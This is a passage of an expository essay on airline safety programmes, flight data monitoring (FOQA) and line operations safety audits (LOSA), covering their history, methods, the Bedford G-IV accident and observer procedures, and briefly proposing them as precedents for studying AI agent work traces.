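# Flight Operational Quality Assurance and Line Operations Safety Audits as Precedents for Learning from AI Work

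## Why airlines began to study ordinary flights

Airlines use two programmes, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) and the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), to learn from flights on which nothing went wrong. In FOQA, the American name for flight data monitoring, analysts examine the values that an aircraft's systems record in flight, such as speed, altitude, heading and landing gear position. In LOSA, a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat (the jump seat), watches the crew fly a scheduled service and codes what happens, with no consequences for the crew.

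For decades before either programme began, airlines and regulators learned mainly from crashes, near-miss reports and watching pilots in training. Each of these sources gives a distorted picture of everyday flying.

### What accidents and reports leave out

Accidents are too rare for an airline to learn much from them about its routine flights. In 2025, airlines on the safety-audit registry of the International Air Transport Association, the industry's trade body, had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, according to figures republished by InTravelReport (2026). Two crashes, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for more than 77% of that year's deaths on board. The fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, entirely because of a handful of events. An airline can learn almost nothing from that increase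 about whether crews flew the millions of other flights any better or worse.

Hindsight also limits what airlines can learn from accident investigations. The fullest account of this problem is in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual on observing normal flights from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. Investigators start from a bad outcome and work backwards until they reach an action that did not have its intended result, where they tend to stop and conclude human error. But the crew did not know the outcome when they chose that action. ICAO also pointed out that crews constantly balance safety against the need to fly economically and efficiently, and nearly always do so well. Accident files cover only the failures, so an airline cannot learn from them how its crews succeed on other flights. ICAO still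 saw a role for investigations because they uncover unforeseen technical failures and give people who observe normal flights a necessary frame of reference for what counts as unsafe.

Incident reports are far more numerous, but they depend on the person who files them. A pilot who writes that he "busted an altitude" has described the error, but his explanation of how it happened may be wrong. *Monitoring Safety During Normal ATS Operations* (2003), a conference paper on air traffic services by the ICAO secretariat, notes that fear of sanctions keeps other reports from being filed. The manual gives most weight to a different weakness, the "normalization of deviance". Crews find shortcuts around clumsy procedures and poor equipment, the shortcuts work, and after a while everyone regards them as normal. Nobody reports them then, and better promises of confidentiality do not change that.

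Airlines also watched their pilots directly, in simulators and on line checks (scheduled flights on which an examiner assesses the crew). Pilots follow procedures in a simulator because they have no timetable to keep. The secretariat reported that examiners found fewer than 1% of performances on line checks unsatisfactory, and one major airline put the cost at $1,000 a check. ICAO took the low failure rate as a sign that pilots behave better under examination than they do the rest of the time. The rate alone cannot prove that, because competent pilots would produce it too. But with so few failures, airlines could learn very little from line checks.

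### From crash recorders to flight data monitoring

The flight data recorder, or "black box", was the first machine to record what an airliner did, and it was meant to explain crashes. The US Civil Aeronautics Administration, a forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made these recorders mandatory in 1958. The earliest ones captured six parameters: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. Most of this history comes from *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

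A crash recorder is a poor tool for routine study. In the 1990s it typically held the last 25 hours of flight in a sealed, crash-resistant case, and frequent access wore out its mechanism. Airlines that wanted to examine every flight therefore also fitted a quick access recorder, which took data from the same source but stored 100 to 200 hours of it on a removable disk or card. Modern aircraft of the time could supply this recorder with 200 to 500 parameters, while the FAA required crash recorders to store only 16 to 29.

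Routine monitoring is older than this equipment. *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, traces it to British Airways and TAP Air Portugal in the early 1960s. GAO dates the British programme to 1962, which would place its start with the airline's predecessors, since British Airways was formed in 1974. The programme was first used to validate airworthiness criteria, which concern aircraft rather than crews. Airlines gradually began to study operations too. In the late 1960s Trans World Airlines began to monitor a few parameters of approach and landing whenever its recorders came in for maintenance. All Nippon Airways started a programme in 1974. Japan Airlines put a printer in the cockpit so that pilots could follow their own performance.

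Few American airlines studied data from ordinary flights before the 1990s. In 1991 the FAA selected the Flight Safety Foundation to study the practice, and the resulting report coined the term "Flight Operational Quality Assurance". GAO dates the report to 1992, while the Foundation dates it to 1993. The Foundation defined the term broadly, as using flight data to improve crew performance, training, air traffic control procedures, and the design of airports and aircraft. It found about 25 airlines worldwide with such programmes. It concluded that the greatest obstacle in the United States was the fear that someone would use the data for other purposes, such as disciplining a pilot or suing an airline.

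In July 1995 the FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration project. It bought quick access recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines, United, US Airways and Continental, and promised not to use the data for enforcement. By December 1997, GAO counted about 33 foreign airlines with programmes and four American ones, which were the three in the project and Alaska Airlines. The FAA's project manager opposed making the programme compulsory at that stage because he expected a mandate to stifle innovation and to get minimal compliance from airlines and pilots who did not want it.

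ICAO instead chose to require flight data monitoring. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO specialists discussed a standard in 1998 and the ICAO Council adopted one in 2001. ICAO recommended monitoring from January 2002 for aircraft with a certificated take-off weight above 20,000 kg, and required it from 1 January 2005 for those above 27,000 kg, which includes the larger regional jets and bigger airliners. The higher threshold was a compromise to spare operators of smaller aircraft the cost. The standard also required programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of their data.

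### From training research to the jump seat

LOSA, unlike FOQA, grew out of crew resource management (CRM), the training that airlines give pilots in how to communicate, share work and use all the help available to them. CRM started as an attempt to reduce accidents blamed on pilot error. By the early 1990s, researchers and airlines wanted to know what crews did with it after the training.

The University of Texas at Austin took up that question in 1991 with FAA funding. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, a later account by the method's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues, the decisive request came from Delta Air Lines in 1994. Delta had built a new CRM course, and its managers asked whether the training carried over to the line (ordinary scheduled flights). They had simulator sessions and line checks to go on, but many of them thought that these, though good at exposing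 weak flying skills, were poor at showing how crews really worked together.

Delta and the Texas group therefore put observers on the jump seat. The developers worried most that pilots would act as if they were being examined again, so pilots received a letter stating that the observations were not check rides and that all data would go straight to the university. Within three months the observers had watched more than 450 flights. They wrote a narrative of each phase and rated behaviour such as leadership, workload management and how the pilots monitored each other. Over the next two years TWA, US Airways and American Airlines commissioned similar audits.

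These audits of teamwork became LOSA when the Texas group, influenced by contemporary research on human error, had observers also record threats (conditions or mistakes from outside the cockpit, such as bad weather or a controller's slip), the crew's own errors, and how the crew managed both. Klinect and colleagues date the first audit of this kind to 1996, at Continental Airlines, while the FAA's history of the method gives 1997. The earlier date seems better supported because it comes from people who did the work, and because Captain Don Gunther, Continental's manager of human factors training, also used 1996 as the baseline when he reported on the airline's follow-up audit of 2000.

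ICAO endorsed LOSA in 1999 and published a manual for it in 2002. By ICAO's count, the LOSA archive covered more than 2,000 observed flights at eight operators by February 2002. The Texas researchers had already claimed more than 3,500 in 1999, so ICAO's lower figure presumably leaves out the earlier audits that rated only teamwork. In 2001 James Klinect, who had led LOSA's development as a doctoral student, founded a private company, the LOSA Collaborative, to take over the work, because airlines were asking for so much help that the researchers were spending more time running audits than doing research.

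### How the two programmes came to be paired

The methods that had disappointed Delta before LOSA was developed were simulator sessions and line checks. Delta could hardly have been dissatisfied with flight data, because it was not yet analysing any. It asked its question a year before the FAA's demonstration project began, and in December 1997 GAO still listed it among the airlines that were only considering a FOQA programme. People who meet both programmes today often think LOSA was invented to fill gaps in flight data. The FAA's history can be read that way because it says LOSA was developed because "existing data collection methods" were inadequate.

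The argument for using FOQA and LOSA together came later, and its first half was made without LOSA. GAO wrote in 1997 that data from aircraft sensors show "what" happened, while reports from pilots and other staff are more likely to explain "why". It proposed asking the crew for the explanation. Two years later the psychologist Robert Helmreich, who led the Texas project, added observers. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) listed five sources of data, each showing a different aspect of flight operations: formal evaluations, incident reports, crew surveys, FOQA and LOSA. It described FOQA as providing "a reliable indication of what happens but not why things happen", a remark now better remembered than most of the paper.

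ICAO made the same case at more length in a 2002 manual. Recorder data show how often and where aircraft pass the limits an airline has set, but not the human behaviour that came before, so pilots' reports are still needed for context. ICAO thought airlines underused recorders for reasons of cost, culture and law, and valued them for showing where crews drift towards the edge of safe operation. It also wanted direct observation of flights that go well. The secretariat's paper of the following year overstated the case by claiming that all the older sources, including flight data, derive from "occurrences". A quick access recorder also runs on uneventful flights, so the criticism applies only when analysts look at nothing but the flagged events.

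By 2011 it was standard to argue that analysis of flight recorder data cannot identify crew behaviour or its setting. Roohollah Khoshkhoo of IranAir and his co-authors gave this reason for their airline's audits in work that appears in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

The claim is plausible, but neither the 1999 paper nor the 2002 manual tested it. Helmreich and his two colleagues made it in passing in a paper about their own method. The manual's acknowledgements single out all three for their help, so the two texts are not independent sources. Recorders are weak at showing why a crew acted as it did, but observers can get this wrong too. They see and hear the crew, which is much more than a sensor does, but they still have to infer what the crew was thinking.

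### Where the programmes stand now

The two have very different legal status. Flight data monitoring is compulsory in much of the world. The 2008 wording of the ICAO standard, reproduced in SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, requires operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kg to run a flight data analysis programme as part of their safety management system. The European Union's air operations regulation has a matching requirement with the same weight threshold.

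The United States has kept its programme voluntary. PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026) reports that the guidance in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) was still in force in 2026, and that an airline that wants to take part must submit a plan for the agency's approval. The article summarises a January 2026 notice in which the FAA moved to renew its collection of information under the programme. The FAA (2022) told Congress that 33 air carriers, roughly a third of those it counted, had FOQA programmes. Many of the carriers without one may be small.

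LOSA is voluntary for American airlines too, and the FAA supervises it even less. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), also still current, doesn't require airlines to get approval for an audit or share the results. In 2025, ICAO was still selling the first edition of its LOSA manual, published in 2002.

| | Flight data monitoring | LOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Began as | a check on airworthiness, early 1960s | a check on training, 1991–1994 |
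| ICAO | standard since 2005, above 27,000 kg | manual of 2002 |
| United States | voluntary, with an FAA-approved plan | voluntary, no approval needed |
| Known extent | 33 US carriers in 2022 | over 30,000 observations, more than 80 airlines |

The latest figure for LOSA comes from the LOSA Collaborative's website in early 2026. The company had passed 25,000 observations in 2016, so on these round figures the archive has grown more slowly since then than it did in the boom years. Nobody outside the company seems to have a better count. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, an article in an aviation encyclopedia, notes only that the extent of continued use is not reliably known. Related schemes exist under other names. For example, ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider, reports nearly 20,000 flight observations since 2019 from an observatory that relies on volunteer pilots' operational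 knowledge.

### The same problem in AI work

AI developers now face a choice similar to the one airlines faced. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each run can leave a trace, which is a stored record of the agent's instructions, the text it produced, its tool calls and their results, and the time of each. Most runs, like most flights, end without incident, and the few failures that people investigate are not representative.

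A quick access recorder stores the movement of an aircraft's controls but none of the conversation in the cockpit. A trace of an AI agent's work includes the words that passed between the agent, its user and its tools, and sometimes the text in which the model worked through the problem before acting. A trace may therefore show why the agent acted as well as what it did, but whether it does is an empirical question. Airlines have spent several decades on a narrower form of that question, which is whether a full record is enough to learn from or someone also has to watch the work being done.

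## Recorded parameters: how flight data monitoring works and what it finds

Flight data monitoring reduces huge volumes of sensor readings to a few hundred cases a month that people can examine. One of the oldest and best-described programmes is British Airways' SESMA (Special Event Search and Master Analysis), named after software the airline wrote in the 1970s. *FOQA*, an abridged talk from the late 1990s by the airline's Captain Mike Holtom, explains how British Airways used it. *Helicopter Operational Monitoring Project* (Larder, Powrie and Wright, 1997) had already reviewed the programme for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which wanted to know whether the method would work for helicopters. The two accounts agree on the main figures, but they are not fully independent, since the CAA had worked with the airline on flight data for nearly 30 years.

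### From sensors to stored values

A Boeing 777 had about 60,000 parameters available, according to *Flight Data Analysis* (Campbell, 2021), a set of slides by an engineer who managed Cathay Pacific's programme in 2001 and 2002. The aircraft's quick access recorder stored about 2,000 of them, or about 3%, and its crash recorder stored 700.

At British Airways, maintenance staff removed the disks and tapes overnight, and robots loaded them into replay machines. Holtom reported that the airline analysed about 94% of its flights, and nearly all flights by newer aircraft types. Cathay Pacific analysed 80%. Airbus advises airlines to monitor at least 90% of flights.

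Recorders store each parameter at a fixed rate, which according to GAO ranges from many times a second to about once a minute. Normal acceleration (roughly, the vertical g-force) needs the fastest rate because a hard landing produces only a brief spike. Modern aircraft of the time recorded it up to 16 times a second. Even at that rate, as Holtom pointed out, an analyst cannot tell whether a stored value came at the start or the end of its 62.5-millisecond interval, or whether it was the highest value the aircraft reached.

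Combining parameters is harder. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a crew lowered the flaps before the aircraft had slowed to the permitted speed. Airspeed and flap position come from different sensors, and the recorder may sample them at different rates, so the order of two changes less than a second apart can be uncertain. Onboard computers add further delays, and the pilot's display may lag behind the recording or run ahead of it. Programmers therefore commonly test more than one sample before they flag anything.

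Faulty readings are also fairly common. Software can reject a value that is outside the possible range or too far from the previous value to be physically possible, and it can substitute an estimate, which analysts need to be able to identify. These tests miss errors that look plausible. Campbell described an in-flight engine shutdown on an Airbus A330 where the cockpit display had warned of low oil pressure, but the recorded parameter for the same engine read "Not Low Pressure" because of a software mismatch between two of the aircraft's computers. Both readings were plausible, so no range test could have shown which was correct. For complex aircraft, Campbell advised gathering data from several sources.

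### How software flags an event

The software checks each flight against a list of events, which are rules that describe something the airline wants to know about. SESMA had around 65. The American airlines that GAO studied defined 40 to 80 for each aircraft type. Some rules need only one signal, such as whether the stick shaker, which warns pilots of an approaching stall, is on. Most combine several parameters, and a few, such as the one for landing too far down the runway, need complex calculations.

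| Event | Limit | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive bank above 500 ft | 35° to either side for 2 seconds | Holtom |
| Above the glidepath, below 600 ft | 1.5 dots on the deviation scale for 3 seconds | Holtom |
| High rate of descent, 2,000 to 1,000 ft | more than 1,700 ft per minute | Campbell |
| High rate of descent, 1,000 to 400 ft | more than 1,200 ft per minute | Campbell |
| High approach speed | more than 180 knots within 90 seconds of touchdown | Campbell |

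A rule typically specifies a value, a phase of flight or band of heights, and sometimes a duration. The duration keeps a gust or a single bad sample from triggering an event. If a recorder stored bank angle twice a second, the first rule in the table would need about four consecutive values beyond 35 degrees. A single landing approach can break several rules, and Campbell showed one that broke all three of his. Concorde had its own rules, including one for reverse thrust above 30,000 feet.

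An airline chooses its own limits, which influence how many events it finds. SESMA flagged 400 to 500 a month, most of them very minor. Tighter limits would have produced more events without any change in how crews flew. Holtom described a balance: an airline needs enough events to learn from, but flagging too many can overload its analysts or lose its pilots' trust. Campbell listed the lack of common standards among the method's problems, and event counts can't usefully be compared between airlines that set different limits.

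### Checking, scoring and counting

A person must review each flagged event to decide whether it is significant. Larder and colleagues described how British Airways did this. The system printed a graph (a "trace") of all the parameters from two minutes before the event to two minutes after it, without the flight number or exact date. A pilot from the relevant fleet assessed each trace. The significant traces went to a monthly meeting of a training manager, a union representative, a flight data analyst, an aircraft performance engineer and the one manager who could identify the flight. If the group thought the captain could add something useful, the union representative telephoned him. On average, one flight in a thousand led to a call.

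Analysts discard some events at this stage. GAO reported a case in which the software correctly flagged a pilot's use of a large amount of rudder on landing. The monitoring team saw that a crosswind had justified the rudder, so it ruled the event invalid and deleted it from the database. The reading was accurate, but the limit had not allowed for the wind. Deleting such cases keeps false alarms out of the trend figures, but it also removes the evidence of how often a limit is wrong.

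British Airways scored the severity of each remaining event on a scale where 0 meant no risk to normal operation and 100 meant imminent jeopardy. The airline set 100 at the start of a hard warning from the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which alerts a crew that the aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. The worst events could score above 100. The formula for each event took account of circumstances, so for an aircraft below the glidepath, for example, it used both the size of the deviation and the height above the ground. The airline derived these formulas with a technique developed for the European Space Agency. The technique combined the judgements of pilots, managers, engineers and CAA specialists and weighted each by importance.

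Holtom thought reducing the severity of events mattered more than reducing their number. That is sensible, since a hundred slightly fast approaches may worry an airline less than one near-collision with a hill. But the severity scores are expert opinions expressed as numbers. Neither account reports a check of whether events with high scores are more likely to precede accidents, and such a check would be hard because accidents are so rare.

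The airline then looked for trends in monthly reports that compared the last three months with the three before. Analysts could also rank airports by total severity per 1,000 visits. They compared the events for which a captain should have filed a safety report with the reports actually filed to measure how openly each fleet reported its mistakes, which incident reports alone could not show.

Event counts for individual pilots need more care. In one tally from Campbell's slides, eight pilots had five events each and three had six. Some of those pilots may have needed help, but a few pilots would have more events than the rest even if events occurred at random.

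Three of the four American airlines with programmes in 1997 destroyed their detailed data within 30 days and kept only the trends. This protects pilots, but it prevents an airline from re-examining old flights when a new question comes up.

### Why airlines also keep values from ordinary flights

Events cover only the extremes, so an airline that finds a pilot raised the nose too quickly on take-off does not know whether he differs from his colleagues or they all learned to do it that way. British Airways therefore stored the maximum or minimum of certain parameters, at particular phases of flight, for every flight it analysed. Analysts could filter this second database, called MaxVals, by aircraft type, airport or period to see how crews normally flew.

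Holtom gave the example of the greatest bank angle that each flight reached below 500 feet. Most flights clustered around 3 degrees, with a second, smaller peak at 20 degrees. Every bank angle above 11 degrees came from approaches to runway 13 at Kai Tak, then Hong Kong's airport, where the published procedure required a turn at low level. On 18 of these 1,079 approaches (1.7%), the crew exceeded SESMA's limit of 30 degrees at that height, but none banked beyond 35 degrees.

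The stored maxima show that crews commonly banked at about 20 degrees on this approach and never beyond 11 anywhere else, so the published approach explains the second peak. A manager with only the event database would have seen 18 cases of excessive bank close to the ground and might have concluded that 18 crews had flown badly. The procedure alone does not explain those 18 flights, because their crews flew the same one as the other 1,061 and banked at least 10 degrees more than was usual. A strong wind, a late turn or poor handling could each have caused the extra bank, and a stored maximum does not show which did. Although 20 degrees was normal on this approach, the distribution does not show whether it was a safe angle so close to the ground.

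Even with MaxVals, an airline ignores most of the data it records. van Es (2002), in a report for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, noted that event detection uses only a very small fraction of the recorded data and argued for analysing routine flights as well. Later researchers went further, using algorithms that search whole recordings for unusual flights without relying on preset limits.

### What airlines changed

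Several of the best-documented findings led airlines to change something other than pilot behavior. One airline in GAO's report found far more events for excessive rates of descent at one runway of a US airport than at other runways. It investigated and concluded that air traffic control had set the approach too high, so pilots had to descend more steeply than usual at the end. The airline took its figures to the FAA, and the approach was modified. Airlines often knew about steep approaches already from their pilots' reports, but the flight data showed how common the problem was at each airport, which gave them a stronger case for asking others to fix it.

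Other airlines found faults in their own procedures. Holtom described one that had misread the manufacturer's manual. Pilots add a margin to their final approach speed when there is a headwind, but this airline had calculated the margin from the full wind speed. In a 20-knot wind at 60 degrees to the runway, the headwind is only 10 knots, so the margin would be twice what it should be. In strong crosswinds its aircraft arrived too fast, and either landed with the nose too low or floated along the runway. British Airways told its Boeing 767 pilots to raise the nose more slowly on take-off after analysing how close the tails came to the ground. A third airline found more exceedances when its pilots flew visually than when they flew on instruments, and its training managers reconsidered how much training time to give each.

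The clearest measured improvement was in how British Airways crews responded to GPWS warnings. In 1991 the airline was getting many false warnings. It analysed 300 and found that only 13% (about 39) were genuine. Crews responded correctly to 40% of all the warnings and did not respond at all to 20% of the genuine ones (about eight). The airline changed its policy, introduced simulator training and helped the manufacturer improve the system. In a later analysis of 120 warnings, every crew had responded correctly.

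The airline counted the same behaviour before and after, which is much stronger evidence than a list of problems found. But because it made three changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A system with fewer false alarms would probably have earned more trust from pilots even without new training. The example also shows that flight data can reveal a failing safety system before an accident happens.

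### The Bedford accident

Before the Bedford crash, recorded flight data showed a dangerous habit, but nobody acted on it in time. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, after its crew tried to take off with the gust lock on. The gust lock holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. All seven people on board died. The crew would have found the problem if they had done the required flight control check, in which a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder fully in each direction.

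The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then looked at earlier flights. According to its *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the aircraft's quick access recorder held 303 hours of data covering 176 take-offs, the last of which was the accident. Investigators found complete control checks before two of them and partial checks before 16. The same two pilots had flown every time, so they had omitted a complete check before 173 of the previous 175 take-offs, which the NTSB gives as 98%.

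The pilots' few checks were concentrated in the earliest recorded take-offs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) listed them by take-off number. Eight of the first 14 take-offs had at least a partial check, including the only two complete ones. The remaining 162 had only ten checks, all partial. A contract pilot who had flown with one of the two men several years earlier remembered him making a complete check before every flight. Perhaps he gradually lost the habit, or perhaps he was more careful when flying with someone he didn't normally fly with. The recordings begin only in August 2013, so they can't show which explanation is right.

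The data sat on a removable memory card for up to nine months before the crash. The aircraft's operator employed only two pilots and a flight attendant. One pilot was also the chief pilot, so an in-house monitoring programme would have required him to report on himself. Outside auditors had approved the company's safety management in 2010 and again in 2012, the second time at a level meant to show that it was effective. They watched no flights during the 2012 audit because none were scheduled.

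Gulfstream may have been better placed. At a webinar reported by the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2020), a speaker credited Gulfstream's flight data monitoring programme with revealing the missed checks. If that programme was already receiving data from this aircraft, someone there might have found the pattern before the crash, but only by looking for it. Most of the events that Holtom listed concern how an aircraft moved in the air or on the runway. When a crew skips the check, the data show no movement while the aircraft is still on the ground, and software will flag that only if someone has written a rule for it. The NTSB could find no figures on how often crews of any business aircraft made the check, so it asked the NBAA to produce some.

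NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covered 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. The project team counted a control surface as checked only if it had moved fully in both directions, after allowing for sensor accuracy and the tolerances of the controls. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of flights and no valid check before 2.03%, for a combined 17.66% (25,381 flights). Incomplete or missing checks were therefore common, although the Bedford crew were far worse than most.

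News of the accident barely changed the combined rate, which was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterwards, and NBAA suggested that the preliminary report may have had some effect. However, the worst month by far was January 2013, at 6.29%, so part of the fall may have come before the crash. By the end of 2015 the rate was back at 2.03%.

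NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of professional discipline, but its data cannot support that explanation over others. The project team noticed that manufacturers describe the check differently, which might explain some of the partial checks. Flying magazine commented that the reasons remained unknown, largely because the data were anonymous and nobody could ask the crews. The true rate across business aviation may also be higher, because only 1% of business aircraft operators had a monitoring programme, and those operators were probably among the more careful.

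### Evidence on accident rates

Holtom called flight data monitoring "probably the most important safety tool available to aviation". As evidence, he cited Scandia Insurance's comparison of FAA accident data with data from airlines elsewhere. In that comparison, airlines that had used flight data for 7 to 14 years had a lower accident rate than American airlines, and those that had used it longer had less than half the American rate.

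As Holtom reported it, this comparison did not adjust for other differences between the groups. The long-term users were foreign airlines with different fleets, routes and regulators. An airline that monitors its flights decades before it has to is probably careful in other ways too. The figures are consistent with a large benefit from monitoring, but they would look much the same if safer airlines had simply adopted it first.

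A single airline cannot easily tell from its own accident record whether monitoring reduces accidents. An airline with 300,000 flights a year and a risk of one accident per million flights should expect three accidents in ten years, or 1.5 if monitoring halved the risk. If accidents are independent, the chance of a decade without one is about 5% at the original risk and 22% at the lower risk. An accident-free decade would be some evidence that monitoring had worked, but the airline would probably have at least one accident even if monitoring had halved the risk.

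Captain Whitefield of British Airways was more cautious than Holtom. CBS News' *Toward Safer Skies* noted that the airline had never had an accident caused by high landing speed, and asked him whether the airline's safety system had prevented any accidents. "You cannot certainly say that it has stopped an accident," he replied, though he credited the system with promoting a safety culture that had helped.

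American officials had no better evidence. In its cost estimates for the FAA, a contractor simply assumed that monitoring would cut the cost of accidents by 1%. It estimated losses at two aircraft per million departures, at $150 million each, which averages $300 a departure, so a 1% cut saves $3. For a fleet of 50 aircraft this came to $165,000 a year, one tenth of the estimated savings. The other nine tenths came from fuel and engine maintenance, so the financial case hardly depended on accidents. FAA (1998) later declared that the results of its demonstration project "clearly validate the value of FOQA for safety". The results it cited were uses of the data, such as documenting hard landings and unstabilized approaches. They show that airlines found hazards, but not that they had fewer accidents.

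The NBAA figures also count against Holtom's claim that the mere existence of the recorder strongly encourages pilots to follow procedures. All 143,756 flights came from monitoring programmes, yet crews failed to complete the control check on more than one in six. Recording probably does change behaviour where pilots know that someone is looking, but there is little sign that it did so for this check, which apparently nobody was monitoring.

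### What the parameters leave out

Campbell lists "No details from crew" among the problems with analysing events. In the Bedford investigation, the flight data showed that the pilots had not moved the controls fully. Investigators needed the cockpit voice recorder to learn that the pilots hardly spoke and never mentioned a checklist in the about 11 minutes between the passengers boarding and the aircraft reaching the runway. Airlines do not normally have that source for routine flights. Campbell reports that Cathay Pacific made 3,500 readouts a year from quick access recorders and replayed no voice recorders.

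The crew's intentions are missing from the data too. A steep descent looks much the same whether the crew chose it, reluctantly accepted it from a controller or failed to notice it. The data also contain little evidence of workload. The recorder may store when the flaps moved and when someone used the radio, but not that one pilot was reprogramming the flight computer for a runway change while the other was answering a call from the cabin.

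Errors that a crew catches in time are the hardest to find. Suppose a captain mishears a cleared altitude and the first officer corrects him before he touches the controls. The aircraft climbs to the right height, and its recorded path is identical to that of a flight without the mistake. An airline would want to know how often captains mishear clearances and how often first officers speak up, but it can't learn either from the aircraft's movements.

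British Airways' telephone calls to captains supplied some of the missing explanation, but they relied on the captain's memory of a flight that might have taken place several weeks earlier. The airline called only about events the software had flagged, so it questioned crews about only one flight in every thousand.

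## Trained observers: how a line operations safety audit works

LOSA observers watch from the jump seat for mistakes and corrections that flight data don't capture. An audit has an end date, whereas flight data monitoring continues every day. James Klinect told an ICAO seminar in 2008 that audits took eight months on average from planning to final report. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) gives the observation period as four to eight weeks. Most of the remaining time is spent winning the pilots' agreement beforehand and checking the data afterwards.

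Ten operating characteristics define a LOSA, and Klinect told the seminar that an airline whose audit lacked any of them should not call it a LOSA. His company sells audits, so it has an interest in a strict definition, but most of the ten guard against real ways an audit could fail. Klinect and colleagues sorted them by purpose. The first, that observers watch only ordinary scheduled flights, is the main purpose of the audit. Five others are meant to earn the pilots' trust, and the last four to make the data reliable.

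### Preparing the audit

To keep an audit from becoming another line check, management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that the data will be anonymous and confidential and that nobody will use them for discipline. Klinect's company refuses to work for an airline that has not signed one. Every pilot receives a letter explaining the agreement. The FAA recommends sending it at least a month before the first observation. The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before starting an audit, because crews will be unusually sensitive about being watched.

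The departments that must act on the results need to trust the audit too. ICAO described a large airline whose safety department ran its own cockpit observations. The data were sound, but the operations and training departments felt threatened and were not very receptive. A few years later, the airline ran a successful LOSA under a committee that included all three departments and the union.

The committee decides how many flights to observe. It usually matches the sample to each fleet's share of daily departures, with at least 50 observations per fleet. ICAO called a sample of about 50 randomly chosen crews "statistically valid" for a large fleet, and regarded fewer than 25 as case studies. Fifty flights are enough to find common problems but give only rough estimates of how common they are. If observers saw a problem on eight of 50 flights (16%), the true rate could plausibly be from 8%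 to 29%. They would probably miss a problem that affects one flight in a hundred.

Management and the union each draw up a list of possible observers, and the airline invites people who appear on both. Most observers are the airline's own line pilots. Klinect's company usually adds two or three retired pilots who have worked on audits elsewhere, and the FAA considers such outsiders particularly good at noticing hazards that the airline's staff no longer see. Observers also watch fleets other than their own, which discourages them from focusing on the fine details of one aircraft type.

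Writing up a single flight often takes three to four hours, so the company tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. An audit of 300 flights would then need at least 20 observers, and at that pace they would spend 900 to 1,200 hours writing between them.

### Training and observation

Observers train for five days. They spend two in a classroom learning the method and the form, two on trial observations, and the last correcting differences in how they recorded what they saw. The FAA's guidance mentions two to three days, but this covers only the classroom days. Trainers go through the trial flights with each observer individually, and the coordinator can drop anyone whose accounts are not detailed enough. *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations*, which used LOSA data, mentions observers calibrated "to .80 or higher", presumably on a scale of agreement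 where 1 is perfect.

On the day of the flight, the observer asks the crew for permission and walks away so they can discuss it. If they refuse, the observer finds another flight without asking why. Klinect put refusals at about one per 100 flights. Klinect and colleagues advised suspending an audit if many crews refused, because that would suggest that pilots did not trust it.

Observers should behave like "a fly on the wall" in the cockpit. The FAA recommends that they jot a few words in a pocket notebook and complete the form after leaving the cockpit, because watching someone fill it in would unsettle the crew. Observers speak up only if they believe the flight is in serious and immediate danger. They do not record names, flight numbers or dates. Crews often ask how they did, and observers must politely decline to answer.

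ICAO's form includes a short interview for a quiet part of the cruise. The observer asks, for example, how line flying differs from training and how the aircraft's automation can surprise pilots. Klinect ruled out interviewing crews afterwards about why they had made their errors. This helps keep the audit from feeling like a check, but observers must then infer the reasons for an error from what they saw and heard.

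### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

The observer writes a narrative for each phase of flight, covering what the crew did well, what they did badly and how they dealt with any problems. On ICAO's form the observer also rates behaviour such as workload management from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding). Separate worksheets list each threat and error, using the categories of threat and error management, the model behind LOSA.

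A threat is an event or error that complicates the flight and that the crew did not cause but must manage to keep the flight safe. Other people's mistakes are therefore threats. In one of the FAA's training examples, ground staff load 2,000 pounds less fuel than the captain requested, and the first officer notices. The observer should record one well-managed threat and no crew errors.

An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from their own intentions or from what the airline or air traffic control expects. ICAO's 2002 manual divides errors into five types.

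| Error type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional non-compliance | Knowingly breaking a rule or procedure | Running a checklist from memory |
| Procedural | Meaning to follow a procedure but doing it wrongly or forgetting it | Skipping a checklist item |
| Communication | Misunderstanding or failing to pass on information | Reading a clearance back incorrectly |
| Proficiency | Lacking knowledge or flying skill | Letting the aircraft drift on final approach |
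| Operational decision | Making a choice that no rule covers and that needlessly adds risk | Flying through known wind shear instead of going around |

The last type requires the most judgement, so ICAO requires at least one of three conditions to be met. The crew must have passed up a safer and reasonable option, failed to say the decision aloud, or had time to evaluate it but not used that time well. Poor behaviour is not automatically an error. An observer may give a barely adequate briefing a low rating, but should not log an error if the crew broke no rule and added no risk.

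For each error the observer records who made it, who detected it and which of three responses followed:

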